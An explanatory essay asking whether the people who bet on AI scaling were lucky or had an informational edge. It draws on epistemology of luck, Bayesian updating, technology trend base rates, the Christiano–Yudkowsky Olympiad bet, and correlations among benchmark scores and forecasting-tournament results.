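# Was the success of the scaling bet luck or an informational edge?

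## The scaling bet, and what luck and edge mean

The scaling bet is the wager that neural networks will keep becoming more capable as developers give them more computing power, data and parameters, without any new fundamental idea. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes on examples. For most of the history of AI, few researchers expected much from size alone. From about 2019, a small group, much of it in the San Francisco Bay Area, staked careers and company money on the opposite view, and the language models of the next four years confirmed it. The scaling believers are the people who stated or acted on the bet before most of the field accepted that it had succeeded. Some of them now make further forecasts about AI. How much those forecasts deserve trust depends partly on whether the earlier success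 came from luck or an informational edge.

Most of this history concerns three models from OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory. GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained only to predict the next word in text from the internet. Yet it wrote fluent prose and would roughly summarize an article if a user typed "tl;dr" underneath. GPT-3 (May 2020) had nearly the same design but 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many. Given a few worked examples in its prompt and no further training, it could translate, unscramble anagrams, do simple arithmetic and answer analogy questions from the SAT. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. OpenAI did not publish its size, but the model did markedly better than its predecessors on exams written for people.

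The clearest public statement of the bet is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen. Branwen dated it 28 May 2020, the day the GPT-3 paper appeared, and kept adding to it for months. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design that works across many kinds of problem, they can simply train larger and larger versions, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks at once. Branwen named Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, among the few who believed this, and traced the idea to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1998 expected computers that could rival a human to become affordable in the 2020s. Branwen thought DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, held the weaker view that size would help but researchers still had to find the right algorithms piece by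 piece.

Branwen also observed that OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, and so would have little to regret if scaling failed. A laboratory in that position could sensibly bet on scale even if it thought failure more likely than success, so the bet alone is weak evidence of what its staff knew.

In academic language research, the boldest version of the scaling idea was still unpopular two years after GPT-3. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field concerned with getting computers to handle human language. Only 17% agreed that scaling up established techniques with whatever resources this century might provide would solve practically any important problem in the field. Respondents had guessed that 47% would agree, the widest gap between guess and result in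 the survey. About half thought that some problems would need explicit linguistic structure or strong assumptions designed by experts. The 327 respondents were about 5% of the researchers targeted, and Americans and probably Twitter users were overrepresented. More importantly, GPT-4 fell far short of what the statement described, so a researcher could reject the statement and still have expected large gains from scale. Indeed, 57% of respondents regarded recent large models as significant steps towards artificial general intelligence.

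The GPT-3 paper met a cool reception. nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger with machine-learning experience and an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, responded at once with a post titled "GPT-3: a disappointing paper". He wrote that GPT-2 had shown that size mattered when people did not know it, whereas GPT-3 was "just a bigger GPT-2" with middling scores on the field's standard tests. One reader replied that GPT-3 had confirmed what was in effect a prediction in the GPT-2 paper. nostalgebraist later withdrew his claim that this was about the least interesting paper of its kind, though he stood by most of the critique. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen recalled "no fanfare and much scoffing", then a Best Paper award within about half a year and a rush of researchers explaining that they had predicted it all along. Branwen had taken a side in this dispute, and his account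 makes the opposition sound more uniform than it was. nostalgebraist, for example, never denied that bigger models would predict text better, but he doubted that much would follow from it.

### Where the bet could have failed

That doubt concerned only one part of the bet, which combined at least three claims. Any of them could have been wrong even if the others were right.

One claim was that prediction error would keep falling. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and its error is higher when it gave the actual next word a lower probability. OpenAI researchers had fitted smooth curves, known as scaling laws, to measurements of how this error fell as model size, data and computing power increased. But a trend can change outside the measured range, and Branwen himself had expected growth beyond about 100 billion parameters to be hard to justify.

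Another claim was that lower error would turn into useful skills. Branwen's essay explains why it might. A program that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits of information to correct each one. Learning which letters are common reduces this to around 5 bits, and learning spelling and word associations reduces it further. By the time the output reads like English, the remaining mistakes are rare and hard to remove. If a model writes that Janelle ate ice cream "because he likes sweet things", it gets only one letter wrong, and never learning gendered pronouns adds less than 0.02 bits per character to its error. People predict text at roughly 0.7 bits per character. The gap between a model's error and that figure therefore comes largely from mistakes about things like pronouns, cause and effect, or whether someone in a story is still alive, and a model that closes the gap must have learned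 something that functions as an understanding of them.

Branwen admitted that this argument had never convinced him beforehand. Training might have required more text than exists. A model might have kept absorbing surface facts without reaching abstraction, or its design might have stopped improving at a poor level. nostalgebraist raised the same doubt using GPT-3's results. He granted that error had fallen smoothly up to 175 billion parameters, but on many individual tests he saw scores that had levelled off or varied too much to show a trend. Another commenter read the same plots as a series of sudden improvements with more to come. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, an attempt to project the scores of later models, notes that the tests differ from the training task, so nobody can read future scores directly off the scaling laws, and someone who predicted the error correctly could still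 have been wrong about the skills.

The remaining claim was that data, chips and money would keep coming. Branwen put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million, trivial by the standards of big science, and thought that rival laboratories lacked conviction. OpenAI had no patron as rich as Google and had to set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise the sums it needed. Even in 2022 Branwen could list several ways for the supply to fail: hostile researchers in key posts, a collapse in venture capital, or a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that wrecked advanced chip factories. A forecaster with a perfect theory of how neural networks learn could still have lost the bet because of such events. The believers also helped keep the money flowing, since each impressive model made it easier to pay for the next, and predicting an outcome shows less foresight when the forecaster helps bring it about.

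### Three things people call luck

Calling the scaling believers lucky can mean any of three things. They may have made a guess that happened to be right, for example by favouring large networks just because they liked large machines. They may have been well placed. An OpenAI employee in 2019 could look at training results that outsiders had not seen, and may have got that job by chance. Or they may be the winners among many guessers. If 1,024 people each call ten tosses of a fair coin, on average one of them will get all ten right, and an audience that meets only that person will be impressed. This third kind of luck is about how someone came to public notice, and a person who has it may have had good or bad reasons for their guess.

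Philosophers distinguish a lucky guess from lucky evidence. Pritchard (2015), in *Anti-luck epistemology and the Gettier problem*, uses the term veritic luck when a belief is true by luck, and evidential luck when a person has the evidence by luck. To test for veritic luck, he holds fixed the way the person formed the true belief and considers close possible worlds, meaning ways things could easily have gone. If the same basis leads to a false belief in many of those worlds, the actual belief is veritically lucky.

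His example is a farmer who looks into a field, sees a large hairy dog, takes it for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, hidden behind the dog. The farmer's belief is true and he has a decent reason for it, but he does not know that there is a sheep, because he would have believed the same thing if the real one had wandered off. If he instead glances up by chance just as the real sheep steps into view, he is lucky to get the evidence. But he does know that there is a sheep, because a belief formed by seeing one in good light could not easily have been false.

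On this account, long odds alone do not make a success lucky. Pritchard compares a lottery ticket with a bet that he will win the Olympic 100 metres. The chances may be equally tiny, but he would win the lottery if only a few coloured balls fell differently, while much more about the world would have to change for him to win the race. So most researchers' low opinion of scaling does not show that its believers were lucky. Whether they were depends on how easily scaling could have failed while their reasons for believing in it stayed the same.

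The line between luck and edge can be hard to draw. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* describes Henry, who drives through a county full of fake barns and happens to look at one of the few real ones. His eyesight is fine and a real barn causes his belief, yet most people judge that he doesn't know it is a barn, because the same method has misled him all day. A forecaster who extends a smooth curve, as those who bet on scaling did, is in Henry's position if most such curves soon break, but not if most of them continue. We can't tell which is true by examining the forecaster's reasoning, because it depends on how other such curves behave.

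In the other case, from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, Jill reads a true newspaper report that a political leader has been assassinated, and by chance misses the false denials that everyone else has seen on television. Philosophers still disagree about whether she knows of the assassination. A scaling believer who was right partly because he had never come across the respectable arguments against scaling would be in a similar position, so even luck in one's evidence is not always harmless.

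Even if people knew something once, that doesn't settle whether to trust them next time. The farmer who happened to look up is no better than anyone else at finding sheep. If the believers' advantage came from seeing OpenAI's results early, their belief was sound, but the advantage lasts only while they have information that others don't.

### What an edge would look like

An informational edge is evidence, or a better reading of shared evidence, that makes a forecaster right more often than others would be in similar cases. We can test for one by comparing the believers' forecasts with those of well-informed outsiders and with a mechanical rule such as "the trend continues". The believers have an edge only if they do better than both, however good their explanations sound.

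Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports such a comparison for Metaculus, a website where thousands of people submit forecasts and receive scores. Vasco Grilo, a forecaster, compared its predictions on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with those of Laplace's rule of succession, a formula that estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points over all questions and by 0.88 points on the 56 questions about AI. So its users had an edge on AI, though a smaller one than they had overall, perhaps because the AI questions were harder.

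A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an outcome favors one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the outcome under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that forecasters with an edge would get a question like the scaling bet right 80% of the time and forecasters without one 40% of the time. The ratio is 2, so a correct answer doubles the odds that the forecaster has an edge. A regime is a period in which the same causes drive progress, so that past relations between inputs and results still hold. Success within one regime is direct evidence about that regime only.

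A single good result can mislead badly, as Alexander's main example shows. In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when machines would reach 32 milestones. Among the milestones that Alexander could later mark as early or late, the experts' median dates were too early for six and too late for six. The experts also predicted that AI would write a competent high-school history essay in 2023, which Alexander judged exactly right. Grace repeated the questions in 2022 with the same wording. Nine milestones then arrived earlier than the new panel predicted, eight of them outside the range to which the experts had given a 90% probability. The panel expected AI to master poker in 2027, although the judges decided that a program had already done so in 2019.

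Alexander suspects that many respondents in both years named whatever distance into the future sounded reasonable, and that in 2016 this distance happened to match what followed. Only 45 of the 740 people in the later survey had taken part in the earlier one, so the comparison tests the profession and its habits more than individuals. But anyone who had seen only the 2016 answers would have credited the panel with an edge. The same test applies to the scaling believers. Would the same people, reasoning the same way, also have been right in similar cases, meaning other trends that looked as smooth in their day and other claims the believers made on the same grounds?

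## How much one correct bet should change our trust

Bayes' rule lets us calculate how far a correct forecast should raise our trust in the person who made it. We start with the odds, judged before the result, that the forecaster has an edge, and multiply them by the likelihood ratio of the correct forecast:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose we give a forecaster a 20% chance of having an edge, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that forecasters with an edge get this kind of question right 80% of the time and others 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 80/20 = 4, so one correct answer multiplies the odds by 4, to 1 to 1, and raises the probability of an edge from 20% to 50%.

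Now suppose the question was whether a trend would continue. Trends like this one usually continue, so people with no edge are right 60% of the time. The ratio is only 80/60, or about 1.33, so the odds become 1 to 3 and the probability rises to 25%.

| How often people without an edge are right | Probability of an edge after a correct forecast | After a wrong forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 6% |
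| 40% | 33% | 8% |
| 60% | 25% | 11% |
| 80% | 20% | 20% |

One correct answer to an easy question should raise our trust only a little, even if forecasters with an edge are never wrong. If people without an edge are right 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 100/60, which would raise our trust from 20% to 29%. If forecasters with an edge are right 80% of the time, as originally assumed, it would take five correct answers to unrelated questions to pass 50%. The questions of whether GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 would succeed were related.

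So how much one correct bet should change our trust depends heavily on how often people without an edge would have been right about scaling. That depends on the base rate of persistence, which is how often a technological trend continues over a given period.

### How often trends continue

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) measured something close to this base rate for technology costs. They gathered cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen at a statistically significant rate.

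They modelled each cost as a random walk with drift. Every year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount, called the drift, plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the drift and n(t) is the shock. Because the model uses logarithms, a constant drift means a constant percentage fall each year. The shocks are permanent, so if a bad year leaves solar panels 15% more expensive than expected, later falls start from that higher price. In the more common model, costs scatter around a fixed line and a bad year has no lasting effect, which makes distant forecasts look more reliable than they are.

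Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data available up to then. They calculated the average yearly change in costs over six years, extended it forward and compared the result with the actual costs. They did this from every possible starting year and for up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts.

If the forecaster looks τ years ahead and estimates the drift from m yearly changes, the average squared error in the model grows in proportion to τ + τ²/m. The τ term comes from shocks that accumulate over those years, and the τ²/m term comes from misjudging the drift, an error that repeats every year. With m = 5, the typical error is five times as large at ten years as at one year, and about nine times as large at twenty. The real errors grew at about this pace, but the squared errors were roughly double what the simple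 model implied, because a good or bad year tended to be followed by another like it. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model matched the spread of errors well. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be a little slower than forecast.

These results don't give a single base rate, because the answer depends on what we count as a trend continuing. Solar panels had been getting about 10% cheaper each year since 1980. Farmer and Lafond estimated a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be at or above its 2013 level, so a prediction of just "cheaper than now" had a 95% chance of being right. But their model gives only a 50% chance that the price will fall at least as fast as before, since the old rate is its middle forecast. Using their figures, the chance that it falls at least half as fast works out at about 80%. Scaling believers published a rate for the fall in prediction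 error, but most of them didn't say how fast models would gain abilities, so their prediction about abilities was more like "cheaper than now" than like the harder versions.

These percentages may be too high for our purpose. Farmer and Lafond picked their 53 technologies using the complete records, including the years they went on to forecast, so they were more likely to exclude a technology that improved for a decade and then stalled. A forecaster at the time could not have known to exclude it. Nuclear power, whose costs rose, was among the 13 they left out. They also studied costs, and nobody knows whether the abilities of neural networks behave the same way.

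Another difference is that Farmer and Lafond's trends run over time, whereas scaling laws run over inputs such as computing power. Wright's law is closer to a scaling law, since it relates a product's cost to the total amount ever produced. But *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from Wright's law were only slightly better than forecasts from time alone. In most cases the two methods missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. So using a plausible input instead of time did not make those forecasts much more reliable.

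### Long trends and short ones

A defender of the believers could object that they bet on much more than another year of progress, since they expected the gains to continue well beyond the size of GPT-3. A trend that holds while its input grows a thousandfold is surely much rarer than one that holds for another year.

Farmer and Lafond's data partly support this objection. If we multiply each technology's average yearly change by the length of its record, only four of the 53 became more than ten thousand times cheaper: transistors, memory chips, hard disks and DNA sequencing. Laser diodes became somewhat less than a hundred times cheaper and solar panels about 27 times. None of the other 47 became even ten times cheaper. But a cost that falls by 7% a year takes more than 30 years to fall tenfold, and most of the records are shorter than that, so broken trends aren't the main reason for these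 smaller declines.

To put rough numbers on the objection, suppose that each tenfold increase in scale has an 80% chance of continuing the trend. The chance that the trend continues through five increases in a row is then 33%. If people without an edge are right 33% of the time and experts are still right 80% of the time, which is generous on such a hard question, experts are about 2.4 times as likely to be right. One correct forecast would then raise the probability of an edge from 20% to 38%, which is more than 25%.

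But this calculation uses only the fact that the forecaster was right. We also know that the believers were right by predicting that a trend would continue. If someone who predicts this about every trend said in 2019 that scaling would hold for five more orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and it did, he was bound to be right, however rare such long runs are. So we can't tell him from an expert by looking at a trend that continued, only by looking at trends that broke, where he would have been wrong and an expert might not have been. The objection therefore helps only those believers who also expected some other promising trends to stop.

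The 2022 survey of language researchers suggests that most of them did not extrapolate the scaling trend, so the believers in scaling did differ from the average researcher. But they may have differed only in being more willing to extrapolate. That habit can be useful, since simple trend extrapolation has beaten individual forecasters in at least one forecasting tournament, but anyone can adopt it without listening to the believers.

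### The Olympiad forecasts

The forecasters' percentages so far have been invented, because few people in these debates gave numbers in advance. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both research the risks of advanced AI, did give numbers. Christiano expected AI to improve along fairly smooth trends, while Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps were more likely. In late 2021 they looked for a question they disagreed on that would be settled soon. They chose whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, in any year from 2022 to 2025.

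In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad at 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. If an AI won gold, the likelihood ratio would be 16/8 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. If none did, it would be 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. Christiano expressed these ratios in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds. Yudkowsky stood to gain one bit and Christiano about an eighth of a bit, so Christiano would have needed about eight results in his favour to match one in Yudkowsky's.

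In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level on that year's problems. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the model worked under the same rules as human contestants, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. It is less clear whether the result met the exact terms of the bet. In a comment on a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said that his 8% referred to an AI built before the competition, whereas Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025. Commenters on the original post disagreed about whether the result counted, but even one who thought it did not yet count called it close to a win for Yudkowsky.

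If it was a win for Yudkowsky, someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give him two thirds of the weight and Christiano one third. Someone who had given Yudkowsky only a 20% chance of being the better guide should raise that to 33%. Yudkowsky himself thought a gold medal unlikely, if we take his probability at face value.

Even a doubling may be too much. One commenter said he would change the ratio by only about 5% if Yudkowsky won, partly because neither man seemed to have put much work into the question. Christiano agreed that not updating much would be reasonable, and moved his suggested weights to a footnote. The numbers could easily have been different. Earlier in the conversation, Christiano had put the chance of a gold medal by the end of 2025 below 4%, and he raised it after looking at past problems and medal cutoffs. If he had stayed at 4%, the same result would have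 favoured Yudkowsky by four to one. Christiano also considered the medal a noisy measure, because in an easy year a program could win gold without being able to solve the hardest problem.

Comparing Yudkowsky only with Christiano also leaves out other forecasters. Soon after the post appeared, a commenter reported betting the market's price down from 58% to 40%. Early trading was erratic, but a forecaster who had copied the 40% would have beaten Yudkowsky by a ratio of 2.5, more than Yudkowsky's margin over Christiano.

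### Forecasts made before and after the result

Christiano and Yudkowsky gave their numbers more than three years before the result. Much of the credit for foreseeing GPT-3 rests on weaker records, and some people claimed that credit only after the model had succeeded. Philosophers have long argued about whether this difference in timing should matter. Accommodation is their term for building a theory to fit known facts, and predictivism is the view that facts support a theory more strongly when they were predicted.

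Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, defended predictivism with a story about coin tosses. In one version, a person watches 99 tosses of a normal-looking coin, reads the results back and adds that the next toss will be heads. Most people give this prediction a probability of about one half. In the other version, the person writes down 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out as written. Most people are then nearly certain that the 100th will too. Both people have asserted the same sequence, and the same 99 tosses support it.

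Maher argues that the successful predictions are evidence about the person's method. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so even a tiny prior probability that the person has a reliable method outweighs it. Anyone can read back results they have already seen, so doing that gives a likelihood ratio of 1. Maher proved a general version of this for a simplified case in which a method is either always right or no better than random. He also showed that prediction loses its advantage if we already know for certain that the method is reliable, or that it is random.

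Maher thought scientists reason this way too. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev published a periodic table of 62 elements and described three more that nobody had found. Chemists were sceptical, but after two of these, gallium and then scandium, were discovered, they began to expect the third. Two more elements added little to the evidence from the first 62, so Maher concluded that the prediction itself had impressed the chemists.

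Colin Howson and Allan Franklin replied in 1991, and Howson restated their argument in *Reply to Hudson* (2007). They accepted the usual judgement about the coins and gave a simpler proof of it, but they objected to treating Mendeleev the same way. The hypothesis "this person can predict coin tosses" implies nothing about any particular toss until the person commits to a result. But Mendeleev's theory implied that the missing elements existed, and there was no rival explanation at the time. Gallium would therefore have supported the theory strongly even if Mendeleev had known about it when he drew up the table. Howson added that if enough computers print strings of ones and zeros, one string is sure to match the tosses without any skill.

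The two sides of this dispute agree on a lot. *State of the field*, a survey of the debate, notes that most predictivists accept that accommodated evidence gives a theory some support. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, the philosopher John Worrall denied that the order of theory and evidence matters in itself and argued that Maher's view, properly understood, is a less well-stated version of his own. Howson and Franklin agreed with Maher that timing matters when we judge whether a person has a reliable method.

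Trust in the scaling theory should be separate from trust in the people who bet on it. GPT-3's results are equally strong evidence that scale works, no matter who claimed it or when. But they are evidence of a person's foresight only if that person had committed to a view beforehand. Someone who first announced in 2021 that GPT-3 had been predictable may have understood why it worked, but the announcement should barely change how much we trust their next forecast.

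Howson's algebra also applies to people whose earlier view was vague. Suppose a researcher believed in 2018 that size mattered to some extent, and filled in the extent after seeing GPT-3. Howson showed that, under a mild assumption, a theory whose missing number comes from the data ends up exactly as probable as the vague version was beforehand. If a researcher had instead named the right number in advance, with a theory that started out equally plausible, that theory would have gained more probability, and the gain would have been larger the less likely the result had seemed. A theory that started out far less plausible could still end up less probable than the one filled in afterward.

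Advance statements matter less when the pattern is obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a variation by the philosopher Marc Lange in which the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. If both people now say that the next toss will be tails, we trust the one who watched about as much as the one who predicted, because anyone can see how the sequence continues. Similarly, once the curve for language models' prediction error has been published, someone who first saw it in 2021 can extend it about as well as someone who drew it in 2019. The new skills followed no such visible pattern, so someone who had said in 2019 which ones would appear, and at roughly what model size, would deserve much more credit.

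By this standard, Branwen's essay doesn't count as a prediction of GPT-3, since he dated it to the day the GPT-3 paper appeared. But it was public almost three years before GPT-4, so the parts he wrote before GPT-4's results were known can count as a prediction of that model.

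## Why many correct forecasts of one trend count as few

A person who expected larger models to improve in general was also right that they would translate better, write working programs and pass exams. These successes are weaker evidence of skill than the same number of independent forecasts would be, because they all followed from one expectation. Similarly, someone who predicts rain tomorrow for ten neighbouring towns will be right or wrong about nearly all of them depending on whether a single storm arrives, so his ten results are little better evidence of his skill than one would be.

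The more closely the results of several forecasts are correlated, the less evidence they add beyond a single forecast. The effective number of forecasts is the number of independent forecasts that would provide as much evidence as the correlated set.

### Calculating the effective number

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that several dependent sources are worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones. The result follows from the variance of an average. Suppose someone makes n forecasts whose errors all have the same variance, σ², which measures how widely they scatter, and every pair of errors has the same correlation, r. If r is 0, knowing one error doesn't help predict another, and if r is 1, the errors always move together.

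To find the variance of the average error, we add up the n variances, each equal to σ², and the n(n − 1) covariances between different forecasts, each equal to rσ², and divide the total by n²:

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the forecasts were independent, k of them would have an average error with variance σ²/k. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for k gives the effective number:

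effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The same calculation works whether we average one person's scores on n questions to judge their skill or average n people's answers to one question.

As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. Each error has a part of its own and a part it shares with the others. Averaging gradually cancels the separate parts, but the variance of the shared part stays at rσ² however many forecasts we add.

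| Correlation between errors | 5 forecasts are worth | 17 forecasts are worth | 100 forecasts are worth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 17 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the first five forecasts are worth 1.7 independent ones, and the next 95 add only another 0.3.

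*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) gives the same ceiling for experts who state probabilities. In its model, even a very large group of equally correlated experts provides at most 1/r times as much evidence as one member. So if one correct forecast multiplies the odds of an edge by some likelihood ratio, we can estimate the effect of several by raising that ratio to the power of the effective number of forecasts. This is an approximation, but multiplying the ratios as if the forecasts were independent can be wrong by a much larger factor.

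### How closely benchmark scores move together

Language models' abilities are correlated, much like the weather in the ten towns. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, ranked the same models. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and around 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median across all pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, so the formula gives 17 / (1 + 16 × 0.73), or about 1.3. If errors in forecasting these benchmarks were as correlated as the scores, 17 correct forecasts would count as little more than one.

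Forecasting benchmarks in different subjects adds little independent evidence. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as coding and mathematics. Even at the lower correlation, 17 forecasts count as only 1.4 independent ones.

Correlation makes correct answers much weaker evidence of an edge. In the earlier example, where people without an edge were right 60% of the time, five correct answers to unrelated questions raised the probability of an edge from 20% to just over 50%. With a correlation of 0.73, the same five answers would raise it only to about 27%, and more correct answers would barely change it.

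Principal component analysis is another way to estimate the effective number. It finds the weighted combination of scores on which models differ most, called the first component. If all pairs of benchmarks have the same correlation r, this component accounts for (1 + (n − 1)r) / n of the total variation, and the effective number is 1 divided by that share. The effective number is then 2 if the first component accounts for half of the variation, and 1.25 if it accounts for 80%.

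In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the largest component accounted for about half of the variation in benchmark scores, and every benchmark contributed to it positively. The next component, which barely stood out from noise, separated Anthropic's Claude models from several OpenAI models, because the Claude models were relatively good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics.

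*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard of 4,576 models scored on six benchmarks. The largest component accounted for 76% of the variation, which implies an effective number of about 1.3. The paper's own measure, effective dimensionality, is the square of the total variation divided by the sum of the squares of each component's variation. It equals 1 if one component accounts for all the variation and 6 if six components share it equally. It was 1.7 for this leaderboard, a little above 1.3 because it gives more weight to the smaller components. Two of the benchmarks, one of reasoning puzzles and one of exam questions from many subjects, had a correlation of 0.96, so including both nearly counted one result twice. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) also found low effective dimensionality in three families of leaderboards.

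*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), an earlier study, connects the common component to computing power. It examined 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models that one developer built to the same recipe in different sizes. One component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in their scores. Within each family, a model's score on that component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. This strongly supports the scaling bet. But because more computing power raised most of the scores together, success on many benchmarks gives little extra evidence about the people who made the bet.

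Scores may have become less closely related since then. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one component explained 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models released from March 2023 to March 2024. The share was 64% among models released after developers began training models to reason at length before answering. That would raise the effective number from about 1.1 to 1.6. Krakauer treats the change as provisional because the earlier group had eight models and the later one only four.

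Most of these correlations depend heavily on which models are in the sample. If it runs from GPT-2 to the models of 2025, scores on almost any two benchmarks will be correlated, because the early models are bad at everything and the late ones are good at most things. Sha and Zhao found a case where the choice of models reversed the sign of the correlation. Across all 4,576 models, scores on competition mathematics and on reasoning about short stories had a correlation of about +0.5, mainly because larger models did better on both. Among 188 selected models, it was −0.64. Predicting that larger models will improve at both tasks is therefore close to making one forecast, while predicting which models will be better at mathematics than at stories tests something else.

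Another problem is that these figures all describe scores, while the formula needs the correlation between forecast errors. If forecasters in 2022 had known exactly how capable models would be in general by 2025, stronger models would still have scored higher across benchmarks. But the remaining forecast errors would have come from quirks of each benchmark, such as how many wrong answers its key contained, and might have been nearly independent. Errors can also be more correlated than scores. Two benchmarks may rank today's models quite differently, but a forecaster who underestimates how much companies will spend on training will be too low on both. The effective number of 1.3 is therefore a rough guide, because the correlation between errors could be higher or lower than 0.73.

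The little direct evidence available suggests that forecasting errors are correlated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on short-term questions) both underestimated progress on several benchmarks. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were better calibrated, but someone who underestimated progress on one benchmark was likely to underestimate it on the others.

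### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament from June to October 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields, and rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants answered 172 questions, 38 of which had known outcomes by mid-2025.

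The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four AI outcomes that then occurred. Three were scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long passages). The fourth was the gold-medal performance at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad.

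| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups expected slower progress, but the experts were closer every time. On average they gave these outcomes 24.6%, against 9.7% from the superforecasters.

The four outcomes were not independent. A program that can win gold at the Olympiad will very probably also do well on MATH, and if AI progress was faster than a forecaster expected, all four outcomes became more likely at once. If we multiplied the four ratios as though the outcomes were independent, the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, and someone who had thought it 20% likely that the experts were the better guide to AI should raise that to 94%. But this calculation assumes that the experts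 saw 1 chance in 500 of all four outcomes occurring, and the superforecasters 1 in 32,000. Hardly anyone in either group would have accepted such odds.

Treating the four outcomes as one event instead gives a ratio of about 3 to 1, which should move the person who started at 20% to about 43%. This ratio is the geometric mean of the four ratios (the number whose fourth power is their product, 65). Assuming that the outcomes were as closely linked as the stated probabilities allow gives a similar answer. The chance of all four would then equal the chance of the least likely one, which was Olympiad gold for both groups, so the ratio would be 8.6 to 2.3, or 3.7 to 1. The right ratio is probably between 3 to 1 and 65 to 1. If forecast errors had a correlation of 0.5, the four results would count as 1.6 independent ones, and the ratio would be about 5 to 1.

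Even a ratio of 65 to 1 would not be evidence for the scaling believers in particular, because the domain experts were a different group. The Institute recruited the experts for their knowledge of a subject, and a person can know a lot about AI without believing that scale is enough. The experts gave the outcomes only about a one-in-four chance, so many of them probably expected slower progress than the scaling believers did. To learn how well the believers would have done, we would need their probabilities on the same questions.

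Across all the questions that had resolved, the experts' advantage disappeared, and superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. On climate technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual amount was 0.01 million.

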